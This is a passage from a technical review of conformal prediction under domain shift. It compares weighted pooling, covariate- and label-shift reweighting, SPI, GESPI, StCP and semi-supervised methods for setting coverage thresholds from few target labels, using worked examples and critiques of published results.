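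A team can instead form the groups on source data and set their thresholds with target labels. Because the groups are fixed before the team sees those labels, each group has 90% average coverage in the new domain whatever the shift. Coverage of a single class still depends on whether the classes in its group have similar score distributions in that domain. Neither study tested this combination, and the weak correlation between photograph and sketch thresholds suggests it would help little on ImageNet-Sketch. It may work better when the shift is milder, as with new people in NTU-60.

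Experts can also choose the groups. A clinic might put the seven skin conditions into a benign and a malignant group. Under the ordinary rule, finite thresholds would then need only 18 labels instead of 63. The guarantee would apply to malignant cases as a whole, so the sets could still miss melanoma too often if they covered the other cancers very well.

Groups can keep their coverage without target labels if the team knows what form the shift takes. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups to overlap and to depend on both inputs and labels. Its method approximately maintains coverage in any new domain that differs from the source by a reweighting from a family the team chose beforehand. Such a reweighting could describe a change in the proportions of known groups, but probably not a new staining method that alters the images.

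Some classes may have no labelled examples. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, predict thresholds for these classes from the classifier's weights, which show how close each class is to competing classes. They learn the relation from classes that have labels and apply only a fraction of the predicted correction, about a tenth on ImageNet, because one badly predicted class can cancel the gains in other classes. On ImageNet classes without calibration labels, worst-class coverage rose by 5.8 points at the same average set size (uncertainty interval 0.6 to 11.0). It still rose by 5.2 points when only 100 of the 1,000 classes had labels. The weights are also available in a new domain, so a team could fit the relation on the target classes it has labelled. Octadion and colleagues make no coverage claim for shifted data.

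## Pooling source and target calibration data with weights

Pooling similar classes gives each class more labels for calibration. A team can also pool across domains, because it usually still has the labelled source examples from its original calibration. The invented example has 1,000 source scores and only 50 target scores. Because the source scores come from a different distribution, the team must decide how much weight to give each one when setting the new threshold.

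### Plain pooling

The source threshold of 0.85 covers 90% of source cases and 78% of target cases. If the team merges all 1,050 scores and applies the ordinary rule, the new threshold is the 946th smallest score. About 900 source scores and 39 target scores lie at or below 0.85, so the threshold moves up by only seven scores, most of them from the source. Target coverage rises to about 79%. Calibrating on the 50 target labels alone would give 90.2% coverage on average.

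More source data would not help. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) derives the coverage that a threshold from one domain achieves in another. Let B be the share of source cases that the threshold covers. For independent draws and continuous scores, B follows the usual beta distribution. Coverage in the target domain is h(B), where h(u) is the target coverage of the threshold that covers a share u of source cases. The calibration sample varies as it would without a shift, but the shift changes each possible coverage value from u to h(u).

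In the example, h(0.9) is 0.78. For a model that predicts a quantity with normally distributed errors, this drop in coverage from 90% to 78% means that target errors are about 34% larger than source errors. With 1,000 source scores, target coverage would be within about 2.5 points of 78% in 19 of 20 calibration samples. With 10,000, it would be within one point, so adding source scores makes coverage vary less around 78% but doesn't move it toward 90%.

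Ramos and colleagues calculate that even 10% larger errors lower average coverage by about three points at a 90% target. With 30 calibration scores, errors of that size more than double the chance that coverage falls below 85%, from 15% to about 32%. They also prove that if a shift of any form changes the coverage of every threshold by at most ρ, the chance that coverage falls below a level t is at most the chance that it would fall below t + ρ without the shift.

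### Weighted thresholds and the non-exchangeability bound

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives less weight to calibration examples that may not resemble the new case. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance for each calibration example i, and the new case has weight 1. The threshold is the smallest score for which the examples scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least (1 − α)(1 + Σwᵢ). When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

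They prove a lower limit on average coverage that holds for any data:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (Σ wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The term dᵢ measures how far example i is from being exchangeable with the new case. It is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole list of scores before and after the two examples are swapped. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For target examples, dᵢ is zero. If the examples are independent and the source and target score distributions are a distance d apart, each source example's dᵢ lies between d and 2d − d². Because dᵢ depends only on scores, a change in the inputs that doesn't affect the scores doesn't increase dᵢ.

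In the running example, coverage at the same threshold differs by 12 percentage points between the domains, so d is at least 0.12. Suppose dᵢ is 0.2 for every source example and the team accepts a coverage loss of at most 0.02. The source examples can then have 0.02/0.2, or 10%, of the total weight. The 50 target examples and the new case have a combined weight of 51, so the source examples can have a combined weight of about 5.7, or 0.0057 each.

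The effective sample size of a weighted sample is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². Here it is 55.7²/50.03, or about 62. A thousand source examples therefore add about as much as 12 more target examples would, and a million would add no more, because the 10% limit applies to their combined weight.

Even this small gain may not improve coverage on the target. With normal errors, the pooled threshold covers about 0.8 points less than 90% on average, well within the two points allowed. But few source scores fall near the target's 90% point, so the source data do little to stabilize the threshold, and the spread of coverage hardly narrows.

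If dᵢ were 0.05, the source data could have 40% of the weight for the same allowed loss, which would raise the effective sample size to about 138. But a shift that small could lower the old threshold's coverage by at most five percentage points. Pooling with fixed weights therefore helps most when the old threshold is already close to the right coverage.

The team also rarely knows enough to compute the bound, because dᵢ depends on the unknown target distribution. Barber and colleagues recommend the method when the user has some idea in advance of which examples to trust, as with gradual drift. On Australian electricity data, they gave each observation 1% less weight than the next and aimed for 90% coverage. Weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and widened the intervals by about 7%. If there is no shift, fixed weights preserve the average coverage guarantee, but low weights make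 the intervals wider or more variable.

Weights that decay with age suit a sudden change of domain less well. If the change happened 50 examples ago and each example has 5% less weight than the next, the bound on coverage loss is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percentage points, and the effective sample size is about 39. A team that knows when the change happened can discard the older data and keep all 50 newer examples at full weight, with no loss of coverage.

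### Shifts of a known form

Source data are much more useful if the team knows how the two domains differ. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) generalises the rank argument to this case. Ordinary calibration treats the next case's score as equally likely to take any place among the calibration scores. After a shift, the next case is more likely to resemble examples that are common in the target domain, so the probability of each place is proportional to how likely the example there is in the target domain divided by how likely it is in the source. Weighting the scores by the true ratios guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α however large the shift, provided the source contains every kind of case found in the target.

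The table lists three kinds of shift for which this ratio simplifies. Here p stands for source probabilities and q for target probabilities.

| Kind of shift | What stays the same | Ratio | What the team estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chance of each answer for a given input | q(x)/p(x) | A ratio over inputs, from unlabelled target inputs |
| Label shift | The mix of inputs within each class | q(y)/p(y) | Class frequencies, from target labels |
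| Covariate shift with posterior drift | For each class, which inputs are more likely to belong to it | q(x given y)/p(x given y) | A ratio over inputs for each class, from target labels |

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but each input keeps the same distribution of answers. With w(x) = q(x)/p(x), source example i receives the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x))

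where x is the new input. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 1 − α, so it varies from one input to the next. An input that is much more common in the target than in the source has a large share of its own. If that share exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every answer.

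In the earlier MRI example, calibration used equal numbers of infants and adults, but only 5% of later patients were infants. Each infant scan has weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult scan 1.9. For 1,000 scans, the effective sample size is about 550, far more than 50 target labels provide. If instead 5% of the source scans and half of the later ones came from infants, the effective sample size would be about 190, because 50 infant scans would carry half the total weight.

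Such simple ratios are available only when the shift acts through a known variable, such as age group. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a hospital with labelled data and a second hospital that will not share a sensitive patient variable. If patients with the same value of that variable are alike at both hospitals, the second only needs to report how common each value is.

Otherwise the team has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from the target, c/(1 − c) is proportional to the ratio, and the constant cancels when the shares are normalised. This calculation doesn't use target labels, so the team can keep its 50 labelled target examples for checking the result.

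In an experiment on airfoil noise, Tibshirani and colleagues artificially shifted the test data and repeated the random split 5,000 times. At a 90% target, unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of cases, and intervals with the true weights covered 90.8%. Weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests gave 91.0%. Weighting made coverage vary more, by the amount expected from the smaller effective sample size.

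This test was favourable because the data had only five input variables and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Random forests, which do not assume that form, sometimes gave much longer intervals. They also gave some inputs a probability of 1 of coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight, so the probabilities had to be capped.

Lawal and colleagues tested estimated weights on engineering data with a 95% coverage target. On six datasets where source and target overlapped, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95%, and coverage of the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. These figures count only the cases that received a finite interval. Weighting returned an infinite interval for at most 1% of cases on datasets with an effective sample size above 120, but for 26% at a size of 38, 54% at 12 and 76% at 7. Exact weights produced slightly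 more infinite intervals than estimated ones (28% against 26%), so the small effective sample was the cause, and better estimates would not have helped.

When the target inputs lay entirely outside the source range, the method returned infinite intervals for 98% of cases. This is reasonable, because source data contain no information about errors there. The finite intervals were not always reliable. On concrete strength, about 3% of intervals were finite, and only 67% of those contained the true value.

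The more dangerous failure occurs when the relation between inputs and answers changes, as when an engine develops a new fault or a sensor ages. The inputs can still overlap, so the classifier's weights look normal and the intervals stay finite, but the guarantee no longer holds. Finite intervals still covered 97% of cases on the engines and 95% on the carbon monoxide sensor, but the method does not ensure this, and the unlabelled inputs would not have revealed lower coverage.

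### Label shift

Under label shift, the class frequencies change but each class keeps the same mix of inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with extending weighted conformal prediction to this case. Under the general argument, a source example of class y gets the weight q(y)/p(y), and the calculation is the same as for covariate shift. To test a candidate class, the method gives the new case that class's weight, so the threshold can differ slightly between candidates.

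We now need the target labels only to estimate class frequencies, which is much easier than estimating the 90% point of a score distribution. Suppose half of the source cases have a disease but only 10% of target cases do. Healthy source cases then get weight 1.8 and diseased ones 0.2, giving an effective sample size of about 610. If the resulting threshold covers 92% of healthy cases and 72% of diseased ones, overall coverage in the target domain is 90%.

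With 50 target labels, the estimated disease frequency has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The resulting error in coverage is roughly the error in the frequency multiplied by the difference in coverage between the two classes, here 0.042 × 0.20, or 0.8 points. Chance variation in the 1,000 weighted source scores adds about 1.1 points, and the two errors combine to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the threshold is set directly from the same 50 labels, its coverage has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so under this assumption the source data reduce the standard deviation by about two thirds. The reduction is smaller when coverage differs more between classes.

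The frequencies of rare classes are harder to estimate. A class that makes up 1% of cases is missing from 50 random labels about 60% of the time. Its estimated weight is then zero, so its scores don't affect the threshold. Adding one to every class count avoids this but overstates how common rare classes are. A team that sets a separate source threshold for each class doesn't need these frequencies.

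Class weights correct only for changes in class frequencies. If a new scanner also makes healthy images harder to classify, so that the threshold covers 80% of them instead of 92%, overall coverage falls to 79%. The scanner doesn't change the class frequencies, so the weights stay the same. A change of hospital often alters both the patients and the equipment, and then label shift is the wrong assumption.

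### Covariate shift with posterior drift

Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, allow both the distribution of inputs and the probability of each answer given the input to change. They assume only that inputs ranked by the probability of an answer stay in the same order. If a smoker is more likely than a non-smoker to have a disease in the source population, the same must be true in the target population, though both probabilities may differ. A model trained on source data then ranks target cases in the right order, and only its thresholds need to change. A weaker version of the assumption requires only that no input crosses the threshold.

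Their method sets one threshold for each class from pooled source and target scores. The ratio is w(x) = q(x given y)/p(x given y), which compares how common an input is among members of the class in each domain. Suppose the pool contains n target examples of the class, any number of source examples and the new case. The share of example i is proportional to

w(xᵢ) × (the sum, over every choice of n other examples, of the product of their ratios)

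The share is the probability that example i is the new case, given the examples in the pool but not the domain each came from. The sum runs over every choice of n other examples as the labelled target examples. There are far too many choices to list, so the method computes the sum with Newton's identities, which are recursive formulas for such sums.

Suppose the pool has two source examples, one target example and the new case, with ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The source-only formula for covariate shift gives them shares of 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. The pooled formula gives 17%, 17%, 29% and 38%. The pooled shares are more even, and the effective sample size is larger, because the pooled formula accounts for the chance that the labelled target example is the one with the high ratio.

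Wang and Qiao tested the method on simulated data with three classes, 300 labelled target examples and 1,500 source examples. They also tested it on 1,013 maternal health records, changing the labels to imitate a shift and then using about 100 of the records as labelled target examples. The table gives average coverage at a nominal level of 90%.

| Data | Weights | Pooled | Source only, weighted | Target only |
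|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | true | 93.2% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Simulation | estimated | 90.3% | 81.1% | 88.5% |
| Health records | estimated | 89.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |

Weighting source data alone failed because it assumes that each input keeps the same distribution of answers, and the experiment was designed to violate that assumption. Target-only calibration fell short for a different reason. Wang and Qiao attribute the shortfall to the small sample, but a correct threshold gives average coverage of at least 90% at any sample size.

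The paper's printed formula is a likely explanation. Its score is high for good fits, so a cautious rule should put the new case's share at minus infinity. The formula puts it at plus infinity. For target-only calibration, this error lowers average coverage to 89.1% with 100 labels in a class and 85.7% with 20, so the experiments make target-only calibration look worse than it is. The error also makes the pooled method less cautious, especially when the new case has a large share.

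The guarantee also assumes that the team knows the true ratios. Estimating them is harder here than under covariate shift, because it takes labelled target examples from every class. Seven images of melanoma are too few to learn how pictures of the disease differ between two clinics. The ordering assumption keeps the source model's scores useful but doesn't make the ratios easier to estimate. Wang and Qiao leave methods for checking that assumption to future work.

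### Choosing the weights from the data

Fifty target labels are a weak basis for deciding how much weight to give the source scores when the form of the shift is unknown. A team might, for example, give them full weight if the two samples look alike and little weight otherwise. If the source threshold truly covers 78% of target cases, it will still cover at least 43 of the 50 labelled cases (86%) in about 11% of samples. The team might then pool the data because its target scores happen to be misleadingly low.

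The bound on coverage loss does not protect against this, because it holds only if the team fixes the weights in advance. Barber and colleagues extend it to weights that depend on the data, but the distances must then be conditioned on the chosen weights and could be much larger. They leave the best choice of weights as an open question.

Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, also warn that merging source and target data can severely damage coverage. They instead use source data to learn how the score distribution depends on the input, without weighting individual source scores, then average that distribution over many unlabelled target inputs. The resulting estimate of the target score distribution varies little from sample to sample but may be biased.

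The method then adjusts the estimate towards the scores of the labelled target examples, with a setting λ controlling the adjustment. At λ = 0 the threshold is the one that target labels alone would give, and as λ grows it approaches the source-based estimate. Min and colleagues mainly want the size of prediction sets to depend less on which few examples the team happened to label, and they describe a trade-off between that stability and marginal coverage. A larger λ therefore gives steadier sets only if scores depend on inputs in much the same way in both domains. Other methods let source scores move the threshold only within limits that the target scores set.

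## Using source scores to steady a threshold set by target labels

With 15 target labels and a 90% coverage target, the ordinary threshold is the largest of the 15 scores. Its coverage averages 93.75%, above the target, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points between samples. A threshold set from a thousand source scores would vary much less, but it may be wrong after a change of domain. Weighted pooling requires the team to decide how much weight to give the source scores. Several newer methods avoid that decision by using the target scores to set a lower and an upper limit for the threshold, and the source scores only to pick a point between them.

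The limits keep the threshold between the 13th smallest and the largest of the 15 target scores. A threshold at the 13th smallest score would cover 13/16 of future target cases on average, or 81.25%, and one at the largest would cover 15/16, or 93.75%, so average coverage must lie between these two figures. This holds even if the source data are irrelevant, mislabelled or computer-generated, or if the team selects them after looking at the target scores.

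### Synthetic-powered predictive inference

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, describe a method (SPI) that derives both limits from the sample sizes. They call the large auxiliary sample synthetic because it may come from an image generator, but it can also consist of source examples.

SPI first works out where each target score would fall among the source scores if the two domains had the same score distribution. Consider the n target scores together with the unknown score of the next case, n + 1 in all. If every interleaving with the N source scores is equally likely, the r-th smallest of these n + 1 scores has exactly k − 1 source scores below it with probability

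p(k) = C(k + r − 2, r − 1) × C(N + n − k − r + 2, n − r + 1) / C(N + n + 1, n + 1)

The numerator counts the ways to place r − 1 target scores before this one and the remaining n + 1 − r after it. SPI cuts off probability β/2 at each end, and the remaining positions form the window for rank r. Bashari and colleagues use β = 0.4 in their experiments, so each window holds about the middle 60% of the probability.

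A function called the score transporter then replaces a candidate answer's score with a source score. It finds the candidate's rank among the target scores and looks up the window for that rank. If the score lies inside the window, the transporter picks the nearest source score at or below it. Otherwise, it picks the end of the window nearest the score. SPI admits the candidate if the replacement is no higher than the ordinary source threshold, which for 1,000 source scores and 90% coverage is the 901st smallest score.

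The table shows how this works for 15 target labels and 1,000 source scores. The positions are approximate.

| Candidate's rank among 16 | Window among the source scores | Result at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower | ends at the 855th or earlier | always admitted |
| 14 | 750th to 905th | depends on the score |
| 15 | 825th to 950th | depends on the score |
| 16 | 905th to 985th | never admitted |

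A candidate ranked 13th or lower always enters the set, because its whole window lies below the 901st source score. A candidate ranked 16th never enters, because its whole window lies above that score. The windows for ranks 14 and 15 contain the 901st score, so whether a candidate at those ranks enters depends on its own score.

This leads to a short formula. Let a be the highest rank whose window ends at or before position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉, and b the highest rank whose window begins there or earlier. The threshold is

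max{ min{ q, S(b) }, S(a) }

where S(a) and S(b) are the a-th and b-th smallest target scores and q is the source score one place above the ordinary source threshold. In the example, the team takes the 902nd smallest source score, raises it to the 13th target score if it is lower, and reduces it to the 15th if it is higher. The extra place in q comes from the transporter, which rounds any score between the 901st and 902nd source scores down to the 901st. If b equals n + 1, there is no upper limit.

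### Two guarantees and the price of using the source

Even in the worst case, average coverage lies between a/(n + 1) and b/(n + 1), which is 81.25% to 93.75% for n = 15, N = 1,000 and β = 0.4. This holds if the target examples are exchangeable with future cases and the source scores have no ties, and it requires nothing else of the source.

The lower figure is below the 90% target because source scores can shrink the prediction sets only by pulling the threshold below the rank that the target labels alone would require. With 15 labels, that rank is the largest score, because a threshold at the 14th gives average coverage of only 87.5%. Using the largest score as SPI's lower limit would stop misleading source scores from reducing coverage, but it would also stop good ones from shrinking the sets. Bashari and colleagues note that a user can adjust α and β until worst-case coverage reaches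 a chosen level, but they recommend against this because the worst case assumes the least helpful source.

The other guarantee covers the case where the domains are similar. Average coverage is then at least 1 − α − β − ε and at most 1 − α + β + ε + 1/(N + 1). Here ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of the r-th smallest of n + 1 source scores and the r-th smallest of n + 1 target scores, averaged over all ranks r. It is zero if the domains have identical score distributions.

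At β = 0.4 this guarantee isn't useful, because it ensures only 50% coverage for identical domains, while the worst-case guarantee ensures 81.25% for any domains. Bashari and colleagues explain that the β term accounts for the possibility that every target score falls outside its window, which is unlikely when the distributions are close. A smaller β tightens this guarantee but moves the limits apart. With 15 labels and β = 0.05, coverage for identical domains is between 85% and about 95%, but the worst-case range widens to between 75% and 100%.

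The beta distribution shows how SPI performs between these extremes. The table compares SPI with target-only recalibration at a 90% target, using 1,000 source scores and β = 0.4. The last column is the invented example, in which the source threshold covers 78% of target cases.

| Labels and method | Average coverage, identical domains | Standard deviation, identical domains | Average coverage, invented shift |
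|---|---|---|---|
| 15, target only | 94% | 5.9 points | 94% |
| 15, SPI | 89% | 3.9 points | 84% |
| 50, target only | 90% | 4.1 points | 90% |
| 50, SPI | 90% | 1.8 points | 86% |

With 50 labels, SPI keeps the threshold between the 44th and 48th target scores. If the domains are identical, SPI reduces the standard deviation as much as collecting about 220 more labels would, but the source threshold would then have worked without any labels. Under the invented shift, the source threshold is below the 44th target score in more than nine out of ten samples, so SPI uses the 44th score and its coverage is about four points lower than with the target labels alone. SPI is therefore most useful when the team expects a small shift but can't rule out a large one.

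Whether SPI can correct an unlucky sample depends on the desired coverage. With 15 labels and 90% desired coverage, SPI's threshold never exceeds the largest target score. If the sample has no hard cases and its largest score covers only 80% of the target domain, the source scores can't raise the threshold above that score. At 95% desired coverage, the threshold is the larger of the 952nd source score and the largest target score. Average coverage is then at least 93.75%, and a good source raises the threshold when the largest target score is too low.

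### Experiments with 15 target examples

Bashari and colleagues tested SPI on photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, aiming for 95% coverage. They drew 15 labelled photographs as target data and 1,000 Stable Diffusion images as source data, then repeated the draw 100 times. Fifteen labels are too few for ordinary conformal calibration to set a finite threshold at 95%, so target-only calibration returned all 30 classes every time. Treating the generated images as real gave coverage below 95% for some classes. SPI kept coverage within its worst-case limits and returned smaller sets than target-only calibration.

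They also calibrated each class separately, with 15 photographs and 1,000 generated images per class. For the class "lighter", where the generated images resembled the photographs, SPI's coverage varied little and its prediction sets were small. For "Siberian husky", the generated images looked quite different from the photographs, but the sets were still informative.

The comparison with 30-class sets overstates the value of the source data. SPI's threshold at a 95% target is never below the largest of the 15 target scores. A team that used that score as its threshold and accepted 93.75% average coverage would get sets at least as small as SPI's without generating any images. The generated images raise the threshold when the 15 photographs happen to be easy, which makes coverage steadier.

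Another experiment used 1,500 real photographs as source data, 15 from each of 100 other ImageNet classes. The target coverage was 98%, for which the ordinary rule needs 49 labels. SPI used either all 1,500 photographs or only those from the 20 source classes whose scores most resembled the target scores. The worst-case guarantee still holds after this selection if the number of selected examples is fixed in advance, because the source scores may depend on the target scores in any way. Bashari and colleagues also suggest stretching and shifting the source scores to fit the target scores, which the guarantee permits for the same reason.

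Both versions produced smaller sets than target-only calibration. When each class had its own threshold, selecting similar source classes brought coverage closer to 98% and reduced set size further. When all 30 classes shared a threshold, selection made coverage more variable, because it left only 300 source scores and because no small group of classes resembled the whole mixture.

The last experiment used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a recurring American survey of health care use and costs. Bashari and colleagues trained a regression model on panel 19, used panel 20 as the source and treated panel 21 as the target. Each age group had 15 target examples and 1,000 source examples. They aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage varied widely when they used target labels alone, but stayed close to 90% with SPI. Panels 20 and 21 were well aligned, so the experiment shows how SPI can help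 with a good source but doesn't test it with a poor one. A hospital that recalibrates every year on a similar population may also have a well-aligned source.

### A version that sets the floor directly

SPI's lower limit depends on β and both sample sizes, so a user has to compute the worst case. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, let the user choose it instead. Their method, GESPI, runs ordinary calibration three times: on the target data at error level α, on the target data at a looser level α + ε, and on the pooled source and target data at level α. It then combines the three prediction sets:

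GESPI set = target set at α ∩ (pooled set at α ∪ target set at α + ε)

GESPI uses the pooled threshold but keeps it between the two target thresholds. Average coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − ε whatever the source contains, and the prediction sets are never larger than those from target-only calibration. Bashari and colleagues accept the possible loss of ε in coverage for the chance to benefit from auxiliary data, and they prove that some relaxation of this kind is necessary.

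With 50 labels, a 90% target and ε = 0.05, the threshold must lie between the 44th and 46th smallest target scores. The 46th is also the ordinary threshold, so the source scores can lower the threshold but never raise it. Even if the domains were identical, average coverage would fall from 90.2% to about 89%. The method is more useful when the ordinary threshold is infinite, as it is with five labels. With ε = 0.1, GESPI then uses the pooled threshold or the largest target score, whichever is higher. Average coverage is at least 83.3%, the same as from the largest target score alone, and it is higher if the pooled threshold is above that score.

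GESPI treats the underlying procedure as a black box, so it also works for conformal risk control and statistical tests. In one example, the aim was to limit the share of a protein's building blocks with large errors to 5% in a structure predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. With real data alone, the procedure rejected the prediction for every building block. GESPI, with an upper limit of 10%, accepted the prediction for 14.4% of them, which is a modest gain. Its error rate was about 7%, above the original 5%.

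### Stable Conformal Prediction

SPI and GESPI compare lists of scores without using the inputs. Stable Conformal Prediction (StCP), by Min and colleagues, also uses unlabelled target inputs, so it can account for a change in the mix of cases. StCP trains a neural network on source data to estimate the chance that a case with a given input has a score of at most s. Averaging this chance over the target inputs gives an estimate of the share of target cases with a score of at most s. StCP then adjusts part of the network to minimise the distance between this predicted distribution and that of the n labelled target scores, plus λ times the squared change in the network's weights. The threshold is the score below which a share (1 − α)(n + 1)/n of the adjusted distribution lies.

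If the network has a suitable form, the variance of the average set size is of order 1/m + 1/(n(1 + λ)²), where m is the number of unlabelled inputs, compared with 1/n for target-only calibration. A large λ therefore nearly removes the effect of having few labels, but it also keeps more of the source's bias.

To choose λ, the team sets a tolerance such as 0.02 and uses the target scores at the 88% and 92% points of the labelled sample as limits. It then picks the largest λ whose threshold lies between them. The team states that it guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α minus the tolerance, here 88%. This guarantee requires only exchangeability, because the limits come from target scores.

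The published limits fall slightly short of the stated 88% coverage because they omit the "+ 1" correction. With 30 labels, the lower limit is the 27th score, which gives average coverage of 27/31, or 87.1%. The upper limit is the 28th score, which is also the ordinary threshold. With 15 labels, both limits are the 14th score, and the ordinary threshold lies outside them. Computing the limits from n + 1 instead of n would restore the guarantee.

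Min and colleagues tested StCP on five datasets, aiming for 90% coverage with 30 labelled target examples and 500 or 1,000 unlabelled ones. They constructed each shift, for example by treating pupils from rural schools as the target and other pupils as the source. The table gives coverage and average set size for a score that adapts to each input. The "plug-in" columns use the source-trained network's average without adjusting it to the target scores.

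| Data | Target only | StCP | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 89.6%, 3.24 | 89.8%, 3.19 | 91.1%, 3.46 |
| Protein structure | 90.2%, 1.96 | 92.1%, 2.13 | 95.6%, 2.54 |
| School achievement | 89.9%, 39.8 | 91.8%, 41.4 | 93.9%, 47.3 |
| Skin images, 7 classes | 93.0%, 2.32 | 93.2%, 2.20 | 97.6%, 3.15 |
| Kidney cells, 8 classes | 90.9%, 4.30 | 92.3%, 4.51 | 99.8%, 7.57 |

The plug-in threshold was too high on four of the five datasets. On the kidney cells, its prediction sets contained nearly all eight classes. Adjusting the threshold to 30 target scores removed most of this error. It would also have corrected a threshold that was too low, which is a more serious error because it leaves the right diagnosis out of some patients' sets.

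Adding source scores to the target labels reduced the standard deviation of the average interval width from 8.78 to 5.65 on the school data, but only from 0.53 to 0.49 on the protein data. With a large additional labelled sample, the standard deviations would have been 1.48 and 0.07. Choosing λ after seeing the results, which a team can't do in practice, lowered the protein figure to 0.37.

StCP had higher coverage than target-only calibration on all five datasets. Under the published limits, this should not happen with 30 labels, because the threshold cannot exceed the 28th score. The experiments may have used the corrected limits, the 28th and 29th scores. StCP's threshold would then be slightly higher, which would explain why its steadier sets were larger on three datasets.

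StCP helps less as labels accumulate. In a simulation where the source and target had different inputs, trends and noise, it lowered the standard deviation of the average interval width from 1.12 to 0.88 with 30 labels, from 0.50 to 0.38 with 100, and from 0.25 to 0.16 with 500. In another simulation, it lowered the standard deviation from 1.98 to 1.30 with 30 labels and from 0.81 to 0.62 with 100, but made no difference with 500. In both, labelling 70 more examples helped far more than applying StCP to the first 30. About 100 unlabelled inputs gave most of StCP's benefit.

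### Estimating scores for unlabelled target cases

A team with no usable source data can try using its unlabelled target cases instead. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimates a classifier's scores for these cases, whose true labels are unknown. Treating the model's top class as the true label makes the score too low whenever that class is wrong, so the paper's method, SemiCP, corrects each estimate using the labelled example whose top-class score is closest.

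Suppose the model gives an unlabelled image's top class a probability of 0.70, so the top-class score is 0.30. The closest labelled image has a top-class score of 0.28, but the model misclassified it, and its true class has a score of 0.95. SemiCP adds the difference, 0.67, to 0.30 and gives the unlabelled image an estimated score of 0.97. If the model had classified the labelled image correctly, the difference would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.30. SemiCP then applies the ordinary rule to all the true and estimated scores together.

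With 10 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, SemiCP reduced the average distance between coverage and the 90% target from 6.4 percentage points to 1.1. The average prediction set shrank from 1.6 classes to 1.27. On ImageNet, with 50 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled photographs, the average distance across ten models fell from 3.3 points to 2.1. The beta distribution implies that ordinary calibration would need about 470 labels to match the CIFAR-10 result and about 130 to match the ImageNet result.

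The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Coverage is at least 1 − α plus a bias term, which is N/(N + n) times the difference between the shares of true and estimated scores at or below the threshold. Here N is the number of unlabelled examples. If 90% of the estimated scores lie below the threshold but only 86% of the true ones do, coverage is about 86%. Adding unlabelled images doesn't correct this. Zhou and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows, but only under assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

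A change of domain makes the bias harder to control. The unlabelled images show how confident the model is, but measuring how often it is wrong at each level of confidence requires labels. CIFAR-10 classifiers are usually right, so ten labels can be enough. If the model is often confidently wrong in a new hospital and none of the ten labelled images shows this, the estimated scores for confident images will be too low. The method also assumes independent draws from one distribution and works only for classification.

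### Prediction-powered corrections

Prediction-powered inference is a general technique for combining a few labels with many model predictions. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, review it alongside SPI as a way to make scarce data go further. Applied to calibration, it estimates the share of target cases with a score of at most s as

share among the labelled cases + predicted share among the unlabelled cases − predicted share among the labelled cases

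Suppose a model predicts that 88% of unlabelled cases lie below a given threshold. For the 50 labelled cases it predicts 85%, but the true share is 82%, so the team subtracts three points from 88% to get a corrected estimate of 85%. The team repeats this for different thresholds and chooses the one whose corrected estimate reaches the target.

The correction removes the average error in the predictions, so a poor model adds little bias. But the predictions add little precision unless the inputs reveal which cases will have high scores. Suppose half of the inputs have a 98% chance of falling below the threshold and the other half have an 82% chance. Even a model that knows these chances exactly explains only 7% of the variance, so 50 labels give about as much precision as 54 would without the model. If instead a fifth of the inputs have a 50% chance, the rest are certain to fall below the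 threshold, and the model can tell the two groups apart, 50 labels give about as much precision as 90 would.

Min and colleagues tested this correction with a model of the scores trained on source data. With the input-adaptive score, the sets were less stable than with target-only calibration on all five datasets. On the school data, for example, the standard deviation rose from 8.78 to 10.42. With a score based on predicted quantiles, the correction made little difference on four datasets and was worse on the fifth. A variant that learned the score model from the 30 target labels was often worse still. These corrections have no exact finite-sample coverage guarantee, which Min and colleagues give as a reason for tying their own threshold to the target scores.

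### What each method needs and gives up

The table compares the methods for 50 target labels and a coverage target of 90%. The last column gives the lowest average coverage that misleading extra data can cause.

| Method | Extra data | Limits among the 50 target scores | Lowest average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels only | none | 46th | 90.2% |
| SPI, β = 0.4 | 1,000 labelled source scores | 44th to 48th | 86.3% |
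| GESPI, ε = 0.05 | labelled source scores | 44th to 46th | 86.3% |
| StCP, tolerance 0.02 | labelled source examples, unlabelled target inputs | 44th to 46th | 86.3% |
| SemiCP | unlabelled target inputs | none | no fixed floor |
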